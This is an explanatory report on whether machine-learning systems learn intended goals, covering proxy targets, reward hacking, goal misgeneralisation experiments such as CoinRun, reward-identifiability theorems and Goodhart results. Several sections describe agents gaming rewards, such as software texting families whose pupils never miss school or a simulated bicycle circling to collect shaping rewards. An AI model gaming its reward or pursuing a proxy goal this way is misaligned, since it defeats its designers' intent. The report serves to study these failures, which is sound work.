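# Do machine-learning algorithms reliably learn the right goals and measure the right things in practice?

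## What it means to learn the right goal and measure the right thing

Machine learning is a way of building software by fitting it to data instead of writing its rules by hand. A developer gives a training procedure a set of examples, or a setting for the software to act in, and a formula for scoring the software's performance. The procedure adjusts the software to improve that score. The developer then runs a test, which produces another score, and uses it to decide whether the system is good enough to use. Developers build medical risk scores, spam filters and chatbots in roughly this way.

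Both numbers usually rest on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what people care about. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) use the word "specification" for the task of conveying to a machine-learning system what its designers want it to do. They distinguish between what the designers want, the objective the designers write down, and what the system does once it is running. Any of these can differ from the others.

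### A school looks for struggling pupils

Suppose a school's staff want to find struggling pupils early enough to help them. This is the intended goal, which is what the people who commission a system want it to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. Problems can arise even at this stage. The head may want to reach the pupils in the most trouble, while the counsellor wants to reach those whom a little help would turn around, so a list that suits the head will disappoint the counsellor.

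"Struggling" is a construct, an abstract quality that nobody can observe directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) takes the term from the social sciences, where researchers infer constructs such as socioeconomic status from things they can record, such as income. A construct is harder to measure when one word covers several conditions. "Struggling" could describe a pupil who is failing maths or one who is miserable at home, and no single measure will work unless the staff decide which they mean.

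The school does keep attendance registers, so its data analyst uses them to determine whether each pupil missed at least 10% of school days in the year, the usual American definition of chronic absence. This is the target variable, the recorded quantity that a model learns to predict. The target, the data and any constraints (say, that the model may not use ethnicity) make up the problem specification, which turns the intended goal into a training task. Chronic absence is a weak proxy because it misses a child who attends every day but understands nothing, and includes one who keeps up with the work during a month in hospital.

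Real records give some idea of the size of the gap. Wu, Weiland and Staines (2026), in *The Chronic(les) of Absenteeism Measurement*, followed 8,891 children in Boston from pre-kindergarten to eighth grade and examined how well absence separates pupils in the lowest band of the state tests from everyone else. The eighth-grade absence rate had an AUC of 0.670 in mathematics and 0.639 in English, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. This means that a randomly chosen low scorer has a higher absence rate than a randomly chosen other pupil only about two times in three. Test scores are just one measure of "struggling", so absence might do better or worse against another.

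Absence can also be measured in several ways, and the choice determines which families get a phone call. Analysts can count excused, unexcused or all absences, as days or as a rate, on a continuous scale or with a cut-off, which gives at least twelve measures. The 10% cut-off is a convention. In the Boston data, the cut-offs that best balanced missed pupils against false alarms were all between about 3% and 8.5%. Depending on the grade, they would flag 25% to 49% of pupils, compared with 9% to 26% under the 10% rule.

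Suppose the analyst next trains the model on records for 800 of 1,000 pupils and keeps the other 200 for a held-out test, an evaluation on examples that come from the same source but are not used in training. If only 80 of the 800 pupils were chronically absent, there may be too few examples for the model to learn to predict even absence well. This is among the less worrying failures, because the test will probably reveal it.

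Errors in the learned behaviour, meaning the predictions the model makes for old pupils and new ones, can be harder to notice. Suppose a bus route closed during the years in the records, and children along it missed a lot of school. A model that relies on home address and one that relies on past attendance might then do equally well on all 1,000 pupils. Once the bus runs again, the address model keeps flagging children who now turn up every day. Researchers use the term underspecification when one training pipeline can return many models that score equally on the held-out test but behave differently elsewhere.

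Suppose the model's test predictions are correct for 90% of the 200 pupils. In a school where one pupil in ten is chronically absent, a model that flags nobody would get the same score, so the score needs careful interpretation even as a measure of how well the model predicts absence, which is all it measures. *A New Tool Can Predict Absenteeism* (Peetz Stephens, 2026) reports that the Absence Forecast, a real tool from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, correctly predicted whether pupils would become chronically absent in 88% to 92% of cases. Its developers built separate models for Indiana and Rhode Island, and each worked about as well on the other state's data, which is a harder test than the invented school's. These results measure nearly the right thing for a district that wants to cut absence, but they don't show whether such a model would help a school find struggling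 pupils. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses a thought experiment to argue that doubts about measurement and validity would remain even if a model predicted the proxy perfectly.

The last thing to measure is the outcome in use, i.e. what happens to pupils once the school acts on the list. An accurate list can still change little. Education Week (2024) reported on a study in which one warning system identified pupils with severe attendance problems but improved attendance only for those from high-income families. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that Wisconsin's dropout scores came without guidance on how schools should act on them.

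### Labels and rewards

The school's model uses supervised learning, in which every training example comes with a label, the answer the model should give. Here the label is "chronically absent" or "not". The model contains adjustable numbers called weights, which turn a pupil's record into a probability *p* of chronic absence. A loss function scores each prediction; a common choice is −log *p* if the pupil was chronically absent and −log(1 − *p*) if not. For a pupil who did become chronically absent, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. The school's purpose affects training only through the labels, so a model that fits them perfectly has learned only about absence.

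In reinforcement learning, an agent (here, a program that chooses actions) learns by trying things out, without being shown the correct answers. A reward function is the rule that scores what the agent does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the school also wants software that decides each week which families to text, and rewards it with one point for every day that a contacted pupil attends. The software could collect the most points by texting the families of pupils who never miss a day. This would be reward hacking, which means earning a high reward or score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The agent's own choices also determine what it experiences, so a habit that earns points early on can keep it from ever trying the behaviour the school wanted.

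Developers set a chatbot's goals through both labels and rewards. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage, pre-training, in which a model learns patterns from enormous amounts of data. For text, this usually means predicting the next word, with the word that follows as the label. Rudner and Toner call this objective a powerful but far from perfect proxy for giving a sensible response to any prompt. In later stages, developers add reinforcement learning. The reward may come from human judgements of the model's answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of mathematics is correct.

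### Three failures that people often confuse

A *wrong specification* is a target or reward that departs from the intended goal, so a system that scores well on it does the wrong thing. The school's texting software has this fault, and so does the absence model if absence is a bad enough guide to struggling. A proxy can also work up to a point and then fail. A few reminders may bring pupils back to class, where they learn more, but a reminder every evening may bring them in sick and turn parents against the school, even as attendance keeps rising. Pushing a proxy so far that the intended goal stops improving or gets worse is called over-optimisation.

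A system can learn the wrong goal even when every label or reward in training is the one its designers would have chosen. If it then pursues that goal competently in new situations, the failure is called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training it shared its simulated world with an expert bot that always took the right route, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers swapped in a bot that took a wrong route, the agent followed that one too, steering skilfully around obstacles but accumulating penalties, even though it could observe them. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent, which is a failure of ability rather than of goal.

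The mechanism is again underspecification, because two settings of the weights can both do well on the training data but behave differently on new data. Which one training produces depends on the method's built-in biases and on chance, such as the random starting weights. A "goal" in this literature need not be anything mental. Shah and colleagues count a case as goal misgeneralization if the system could readily do the intended task in the new situation, but its behaviour there fits some other task instead. The school's address model is similar, and *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also compares the problem to supervised models that rely on unreliable features.

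The school's held-out test scores the model on how well it predicts absence, so it cannot show that absence was the wrong target. The test data also come from the same years as the training data, so the test cannot show that the model depends on a closed bus route. Detecting a wrong specification requires a measure other than the target, such as teachers' judgement of who is struggling, while detecting a wrongly learned goal requires situations unlike those in training. A good score on a test that meets only one of these requirements rules out only one of the faults.

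These failures can occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, and writers draw the line between them in different places. Shah and colleagues call a specification correct if the feedback during training was correct. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, instead traces goal misgeneralisation to a specification that allows several goals. The two accounts differ mostly over whether the training situations count as part of the specification, but the difference affects the remedy. Correcting the reward would not have helped the agent that followed the bot, whereas training it alongside some unreliable bots might have.

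### What a score is evidence of

Developers usually test a single-purpose system on the job it does. A chatbot has no single job, so developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and treat the scores as evidence of a construct such as reasoning ability. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach insist that validity is always a matter of degree and that establishing it takes argument as well as statistics.

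Convergent validity is the extent to which measures of the same construct agree with one another. If the school's absence measure is a good sign of struggling, it should agree with teachers' ratings and with marks. Discriminant validity requires it to agree with those more than with measures of something else, such as how far pupils live from school. But agreement can mislead. Two warning systems that both rely on absence will tend to flag the same children, and Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure gives a false sense of security.

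Criterion validity is the extent to which a score tracks an outside result that matters, such as success in real work or, in the school's case, later failing a course. Jacobs and Wallach discuss a closely related concept, predictive validity, and stress that it differs from predicting well on unseen examples. The held-out test shows whether the model can predict further absences, but the school needs to know whether those predictions are related to anything else. For general-purpose AI, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world.

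### Who or what settles each step

Training is automatic, which can give the impression that the whole pipeline is. In a typical project the division of labour looks more like this:

| Step | In the school | Who or what usually settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | Help struggling pupils in time | The people who commission the system |
| Construct | What "struggling" means | People, sometimes without discussing it |
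| Target variable or reward | Missing 10% of school days | People, often the data scientists |
| Data and constraints | Which years and which columns | People |
| Training options | Model size, length of training | People, or an automated search |
| Weights | The numbers inside the model | The optimiser, i.e. the training algorithm |
| Test and pass mark | 200 pupils, 90% correct | People |
| Use | Who gets a call, and from whom | School staff |

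Learned behaviour has no row because nobody sets it directly; it depends on the weights and on what the system encounters. Few software tools support the upper rows. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) surveyed the tools available to data scientists and knew of only two systems built specifically to help construct a target variable. Most of the others are used after someone has chosen a target variable.

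### What "reliably" could mean

In the strictest sense, "reliably" means always, so an algorithm that lists struggling pupils would never miss one. A theorem can prove or rule out such a guarantee under stated assumptions. A single experiment in which a trained algorithm fails can also refute it, but is weak evidence of how often such failures happen, especially if the researchers set up the conditions to cause one.

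In a weaker sense, "reliably" means "usually". Testing that claim requires counting how often systems learn the right goal and measure the right thing, across deployed systems, current models or published benchmarks. The count depends on which cases people chose to examine. An auditor who starts from complaints will find a higher rate of bad proxies than one who picks systems at random. Studies of how practitioners choose their targets, and trials in which software makes the choice, are evidence about whether a rate from past projects is likely to hold for the next one.

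For the school, the most important sense of "reliably" is probably "predictably enough to act on." Comparisons between test scores and outside results are the most direct evidence of this, and how predictable the model must be depends on the action. An unnecessary phone call to a family wastes little, so a rough list is enough, but a year of mentoring requires much more confidence in each name. Knowing where the errors fall also helps. If staff know that the model misses quiet children with perfect attendance, they can ask teachers to look out for them. That model may serve the school better than a more accurate one whose mistakes nobody can anticipate.

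## What theory says about recovering an intended goal from training

The strongest guarantee in machine learning concerns the held-out test. Suppose a developer tests a finished model on *n* cases drawn independently from the same source as its future cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that measured accuracy differs from true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2*n*ε²). With 10,000 cases, measured accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of true accuracy at 95% confidence. With the school's 200 pupils, the margin is nearly 10 points, so the score of 90% is compatible with a true accuracy of little more than 80%.

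The bound is dependable because it requires no knowledge of how the model works. It still holds, with a margin of about 2.3 points, when a developer tests 1,000 finished models on the same 10,000 cases and keeps the best. But it applies only while the cases keep coming from the same source, and it covers only accuracy at predicting the target variable, which in the school's case is absence.

### Data that fit two goals

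Suppose two goals call for the same answer in 99.9% of cases and different answers in the rest. A training set of 1,000 independent cases has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including none where the answers differ. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 cases. If the training set includes no such case, both goals fit the data equally well, and what the model learns depends on the training method.

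A held-out test does little to show which of the two goals a model has learned. Only about ten of 10,000 test cases would separate them, so a model with the wrong goal would score a tenth of a percentage point lower, which is well inside the margin of error. That loss may be tolerable while the future resembles the past, but it becomes a problem when the rare cases become common, as they did for the school's address model once the bus was running again. A developer who can think of the rival goal, which is the hard part, and guess where the two would give different answers can collect such cases deliberately. A few dozen of them would be more useful than another 10,000 chosen at random.

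### Working back from behaviour to reward

More data of the same kind would eventually distinguish those two goals, but some other goals fit the data equally well however much there is. The clearest results come from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Engineers use it for tasks, such as driving, that are easier to demonstrate than to specify.

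Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of rewards under which a given behaviour is optimal. The set is large, and it always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, since every behaviour is then equally good. They suggested choosing a reward that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by as much as possible. This rule of thumb selects a reward, but it can't show that it is the demonstrator's actual reward.

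Some ambiguity about the reward is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change any decision. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) therefore examined which rewards would still fit after unlimited data and whether the differences among them matter for a given use. Most of the data sources it studied are good enough if the environment stays fixed and the only aim is to find the best behaviour.

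Rewards that explain the same behaviour in training can lead to different behaviour when the environment changes. Suppose a tutor can visit a pupil at home or do paperwork worth 4 points, and the pupil is home half the time. A visit is worth 5 points on average whether a lesson earns 10 and an empty house 0, or the reverse. The tutor visits in both cases, so nobody could tell the two rewards apart from the tutor's choices. Now suppose pupils are home nine times in ten. An agent that has learned to value lessons expects 9 points from a visit and goes, while an agent that has learned to value empty houses expects 1 and does the paperwork. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved more generally that, if rewards depend on what happens after an action and the odds of those outcomes differ between training and use, a reward inferred from training behaviour could take essentially any value.

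Different data can resolve the tutor's case, because a person who compares a lesson with an empty house directly will pick the lesson. The same paper showed that unlimited comparisons between fragments of behaviour determine the reward for everything that can happen in the environment. The proof relies on people making mistakes. If they err more often when two options are close in value, the size of the gap can be inferred from their error rate, whereas the choices of a person who never erred would show only the order. The proof also assumes that the mistakes follow an exact formula, which is unlikely to be true of real people. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) found another partial solution for agents whose choices keep some randomness, which is to observe them pursuing the same reward in sufficiently different environments or with different degrees of patience.

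These methods assume that the observer knows how the demonstrator turns wants into actions. But people forget things, put them off and miscalculate. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits a person's behaviour into a reward and a "planner", the possibly flawed procedure that leads from the reward to the actions. If the planner is unknown, every reward is compatible with every behaviour. A man who eats cake each night may want cake and be good at getting it, or he may want to avoid cake and be bad at avoiding it. Watching him in more situations may not help, because both explanations can fit everything he does.

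Armstrong and Mindermann found that choosing the simplest account doesn't pick out the right one. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. The simplest accounts include one in which the man wants nothing and acts from fixed habit, and another in which he wants to do exactly what he does. A sensible account is also about as simple as its mirror image, with opposite wants and an opposite planner. The proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible account is more complex than the first two.

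Researchers have concluded that an observer must assume something about what people want or how they go wrong, because these assumptions cannot come from observation alone. Inverse reward design, for instance, assumes that the reward a designer writes is evidence about the one they intended.

### Additions that leave the best behaviour alone

Sometimes a developer has the right reward, but the agent earns it too rarely to learn from it. A common fix, called reward shaping, is to add smaller rewards along the way. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out when these added rewards don't change which behavior is optimal.

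Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on their paper, illustrates the danger with a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at its goal. If the developer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction, a step forward gains 2 points overall and a step back loses 1. The bicycle then gains a point each time it rolls forward and back, so it does best by never reaching the goal. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which this happened in a more complicated simulation. They rewarded progress towards the goal but didn't penalise retreat, and their agent rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

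The solution is to charge for retreat exactly what the agent earned by advancing. Give every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and for each move from *s* to *s′* add

γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

to the reward. Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less; it equals 1 for the bicycle. Over a whole run the additions cancel out, apart from a term for the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does. With suitable potentials, the bicycle earns 2 points for a step forward and loses 4 for a step back. A round trip costs 2 points, as it did before the developer added anything.

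Ng, Harada and Russell proved that these additions never change which policy, or rule for choosing actions, is best. They also proved that any other kind of addition may change the best policy, unless the developer knows something further about the environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that potential-based shaping changes every policy's value by the same amount, which preserves their full ranking. This matters because training often ends before finding the best policy. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) adds that, in a given environment, any addition that preserves the best policies for every possible reward must also preserve the full ranking.

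### Why almost every proxy can mislead

Shaping starts from a correct reward, but a developer usually has only a proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a policy on one reward could never make it worse on another. They call two rewards "hackable" if some pair of policies, π and π′, comes out in opposite orders:

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) but *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′),

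where *J* is the total reward that a policy earns on average.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, cleaning it alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the latter. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, because the unrewarded kitchen can break a tie but can't outweigh a rewarded room.

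That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans only the attic, and only half the time. It earns 0.5 on the proxy and 0.5 in true value. If it always cleans the kitchen instead, it earns 0 on the proxy and 1 in true value. Switching from always cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic half the time therefore raises the proxy and lowers the true value. Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved that when an agent can use any randomised policy, such reversals are possible between any two rewards unless they rank all policies identically, or one of them gives every policy the same value and so offers no guidance.

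The reason is that average reward is a sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. Each reward function therefore has a fixed direction of increase in the space of these frequencies. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change in the frequencies raises one average reward and lowers the other. With a short list of permitted policies, there may be no policy with the changed frequencies, which is why the robot that never randomised was safe. Randomised policies fill these gaps. Considering only near-optimal policies doesn't help, because they also fill a region in which such changes are possible.

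The shaping theorem and the hackability theorem are consistent with each other. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by some combination of potential-based shaping, a positive scale factor, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average reward, as in the tutor's case. A proxy that is safe in this strict sense is therefore equivalent to the true reward, and a developer who could write it down would already know the true reward.

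Skalse, Howe and colleagues found an exception for finite lists of policies, where an informative and unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in their proof, which fails in the degenerate case where the policies' frequencies all lie on one line. The exception has limited practical use because finding the safe proxy requires knowing the true reward. The 2026 paper also extends the impossibility result to agents that plan inside a learned simulation of the world. Even with the right reward, such a simulation will put some pair of policies in the wrong order unless it ranks all of them correctly or gives them all the same value. In this setting, the exception is not guaranteed even for a finite list of policies.

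These results use a very strict definition, under which one reversal anywhere makes a proxy hackable. A dishwashing robot might have some policy that solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty, which would make its reward hackable, but training on dishes would never find that policy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a good definition should separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the goal, and should set a level of true reward below which the result counts as hacking. The theorem means that a developer can't assume an ordinary, imperfect proxy is unhackable, but it doesn't show how likely or how harmful hacking would be.

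### What happens to the option with the highest score

A simpler model of optimisation gives a rough estimate of the loss. Suppose a developer picks, from many options, the one with the highest proxy score *U*. Each score is the option's true value *V* plus an error *X*. If *V* and *X* are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, they contribute equally, on average, to any given score. An option that scores *u* therefore has an expected true value of *u*/2.

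With 1,000 options and a standard deviation of 1 for both value and error, the winner scores about 4.6 on average but is really worth about 2.3. The best option available is worth about 3.2. With a million options, the winner scores about 6.9 and is worth 3.4. The developer is always disappointed, but searching harder still helps. For other variances, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the general rule, which multiplies the score by

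Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*X*)).

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The remedy for this form is to discount the scores using Bayes' rule. If every option's score has the same error variance, discounting corrects the developer's expectations but doesn't change which option they choose. It can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others.

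Errors that depend on true value can do more damage, even when everything is normally distributed. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) derived how much true value changes with each extra point of score. This multiplier is (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*), where *a* is the variance of true value, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance. They show that true value keeps rising with the score if *a* is greater than *b*, but otherwise it may not. If *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, for example, the multiplier is −0.25, so true value falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of score.

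When errors are heavy-tailed, searching harder for a high score can give a worse result, even if value and error are independent. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large one shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. As a rough illustration, suppose a scoring fault affects one option in 1,000 and adds between 100 and 1,000 points, while all other scores are exactly right. (A fault with an upper limit isn't strictly heavy-tailed, but it behaves similarly over this range.) The highest-scoring of ten options will be worth about 1.5 on average, because the fault will rarely be present. Among 10,000 options, about ten will have the fault. The one with the largest fault will win, and its true value will average about zero, the same as an option picked at random.

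Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the error is independent of true value and has a heavy enough tail compared with that of true value, then as the score threshold rises, the average true value of the options above it approaches that of options chosen without looking at the score. If the error instead has a sufficiently light tail and true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise found that the tail of the error determines whether excessive optimisation is useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a harmful case in which low-value options tend to have the largest errors, so selection drives true value to its minimum.

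Kwa and colleagues also studied the penalty that developers use to keep a chatbot from moving too far from the original model when training it on a learned reward. The penalty guarantees little if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, because a model can produce an answer with a mistaken reward of *t* with probability *c*/*t*. This raises its average reward by about *c*, while the penalty shrinks towards zero as *t* grows. In two openly available reward models that the researchers examined, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. This is mildly encouraging, but their search could not cover every possible answer, and light tails are enough only if the errors are also independent of true value.

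The assumption that error is independent of true value is probably the less realistic one. Kwa and colleagues describe a light-tailed error that averages zero at every level of true value but affects only options of middling value. Very high scores then go almost entirely to middling options with large positive errors, and the average true value of the top-scoring options falls back to zero. They suspect that some dependence between error and value explains why true reward has fallen in experiments with learned reward models.

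### Whether a learner might favour the intended goal anyway

These theorems show that training data can be consistent with a wrong goal, or that raising a proxy can lower the true reward. None of them gives the rate at which real systems fail in these ways, which has to come from experiments, including those that measure underspecification directly.

The identification results also leave out how the learner chooses among the goals that fit its data. Every training method has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to arrive at some solutions before others. One reply to the results is that this bias may favour the goals people intend. In the earlier example, if a single separating case is enough to rule out the wrong goal, only the 37% of training sets without one are at risk. A method that chose evenly between the two goals would then learn the wrong one in about 18% of runs. That share would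 fall below 0.4% if the method favoured the intended goal 99 times in 100, and rise to about 36% if it favoured the wrong goal as strongly.

The reply is plausible, because people infer one another's wants all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people share assumptions beyond simplicity. Suitable biases therefore exist, at least in people, but a neural network may not have them. A tendency towards simple rules is not enough, because "lives on the closed bus route" is a simpler rule than most true explanations of why a child misses school. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues also note that a learned reward depends mostly on inductive bias when the situations in use are very different from those in training. Those are also the situations with the least data for checking whether the biases are suitable.

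A defender of the reply would need to test trained systems on cases, absent from training, where the intended goal and a plausible rival require different behaviour. The rival should be at least as easy to learn as the intended goal, or the test is too easy to pass. The systems would have to follow the intended goal across different random starts, datasets and model sizes before the result could give confidence about the next system. Even that would cover only training with correct labels or rewards. If the labels follow a bad proxy, the system would have to learn the intended goal despite its training data, and collecting more of the same data would make that less likely.

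## Experiments in which the training objective was correct

Several research groups have tested whether training tends to find the intended goal when the labels or rewards are correct. Some retrain an ordinary model many times and look for differences among the copies, while others design an environment to test whether the system learns a particular unintended goal instead.

### Training the same model again

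D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, defined underspecification formally before measuring it. A training pipeline selects a predictor *f*, which turns an input *X* into a guess at its label *Y*. It looks for one with a low expected loss on data from the training source:

*R*(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*)],

where ℓ is the loss on a single case. The pipeline is underspecified if it could return many predictors with nearly the same, near-lowest value of *R*.

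D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and *D* is the number of days they stay infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/*D*, so early case counts determine this difference but not β or *D* separately. A growth rate of 0.3 fits β = 1.3 with *D* = 1 and β = 0.35 with *D* = 20 equally well, but the share of the population infected at the peak is about 3% in the first case and 58% in the second. They simulated their data from the model itself, so neither the data nor the model was wrong, yet the forecast depended on where the fitting procedure started.

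Nobody can list all the near-best versions of a large neural network, so the researchers sampled them. They trained the same model on the same data several times, changing only an arbitrary choice, usually the random seed, which sets the starting weights among other things. They confirmed that the versions did about equally well on the held-out test, then ran stress tests, which check behaviour that the application needs but the held-out test doesn't cover.

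The experiments used three types of stress test. A stratified test compares accuracy across groups within the ordinary test data, such as patients with different skin types. A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as photographs from a new camera. A contrastive test changes one detail of an input, such as "man" to "woman" in a sentence, and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

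Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, averaged 75.9% accuracy on a held-out test of ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test barely predicted its score on the pixelated one.

The medical-imaging results are similar but weaker. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease differed more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Chance alone would rarely produce such a difference in spread (*p* = 0.007), although only 287 images came from the new camera. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier had similar overall accuracy but varied more within some skin types. Sampling noise was unlikely to explain the variation for one type, with 798 images (*p*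 = 0.03), but could explain it for the other three. One such result in four comparisons is weak evidence, and the researchers call it exploratory.

For language, the researchers pre-trained BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models' ratings had correlations with people's ratings of between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then tested whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other occupations. The correlation between these results and the real share of women in each occupation was 0.7 for some models but only 0.3 for others. The more accurate models relied on gender barely more than the rest, so a model could do well without the stereotype.

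The health-records model predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using data on 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Staff order extra blood tests, often at unusual hours, for patients who need close monitoring. The timing of a test therefore helps to predict kidney injury, but it depends on the hospital's routines as well as on how ill the patient is, and those routines may differ elsewhere. Fifteen models, from five random seeds and three network designs, scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on the main performance measure. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed the less relevant blood tests, the scores fell and varied more. After these changes, many alarms also changed in each of two models that differed only in their seed, but mostly at different points in patients' records. In a preliminary check, a model trained without the time stamps did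 just as well on the held-out test.

Variation among equally accurate copies matters because a low average score on a stress test could also mean that the training data reward the wrong thing. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had made around suspicious lesions. The marks carried real information about the diagnosis, so the most accurate model on those data has to use them, and every retrained copy would share the fault. If some copies reach the same held-out score without the bad behaviour, that behaviour can't have been necessary for accuracy on those data. A developer can then choose a better copy or add a constraint without giving up any measured accuracy.

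Agreement among copies is harder to interpret, because a training method with a consistent bias can give every copy the wrong goal even when the right one also fits the data. This happened in the best-known experiment on goal misgeneralisation.

### A coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* used CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few routes.

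In every training level, the researchers put the coin at the right-hand end, beside a wall. After training, the agent reached it reliably. They then moved the coin to random, reachable places in new levels. The agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end, but it generally ignored the coin. Agents trained with other random seeds consistently did the same. The reward was correct throughout training, but going right had always earned the same points as getting the coin.

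The researchers next trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Moving the coin in just 2% of training levels made the agents miss it much less often, and moving it in more levels helped further. The researchers also calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would run into it by accident. Even agents that had never trained with a moved coin got it more often than that. They may have paid the coin some attention, but *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment, suggests that a small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava. The same paper describes an agent that kept learning in the changed levels, without any reward there, and did go for the coin.

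The agent might have been heading for the wall rather than simply going right, so the researchers tested this by letting it pass through the wall. It kept going right in all 114 trials in which it got that far. Training also used a second component, a "critic", which estimates how much reward lies ahead. Its estimates were highest at the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The two components had learned different proxies for the same correct reward, even though they were trained together.

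A little variety in training isn't always enough. In a maze game from the same paper, a mouse learned to run to the top right corner because the cheese was always there during training. Scattering the cheese around the corner helped, but the mouse kept using location as a guide until the cheese was spread over quite a large area.

The agent's own success can also create the new situation. In a game that Shah and colleagues designed, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which protect it but earn no points. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around them, so collecting shields was useful. In 200-step episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters, and they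 behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

Gopher, an early DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, did something similar without any change to its weights. Shah and colleagues gave it ten worked examples of evaluating an expression after getting the values of two unknowns from the user. It also handled expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, as in "6 + 2", it still output the question "What's 6?" before answering, although the prompt instructed it to give the value once all the variables were known.

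These experiments left open which goal an agent will learn when several fit its training rewards. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with 108 agents in small mazes. Each agent trained in one or two stages, each rewarding it for reaching an object of a fixed shape and colour, such as a red cross. Brown and Young then offered the agents 276 different pairs of objects and recorded which object in each pair they reached first. The choices formed a fairly consistent ranking. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the others.

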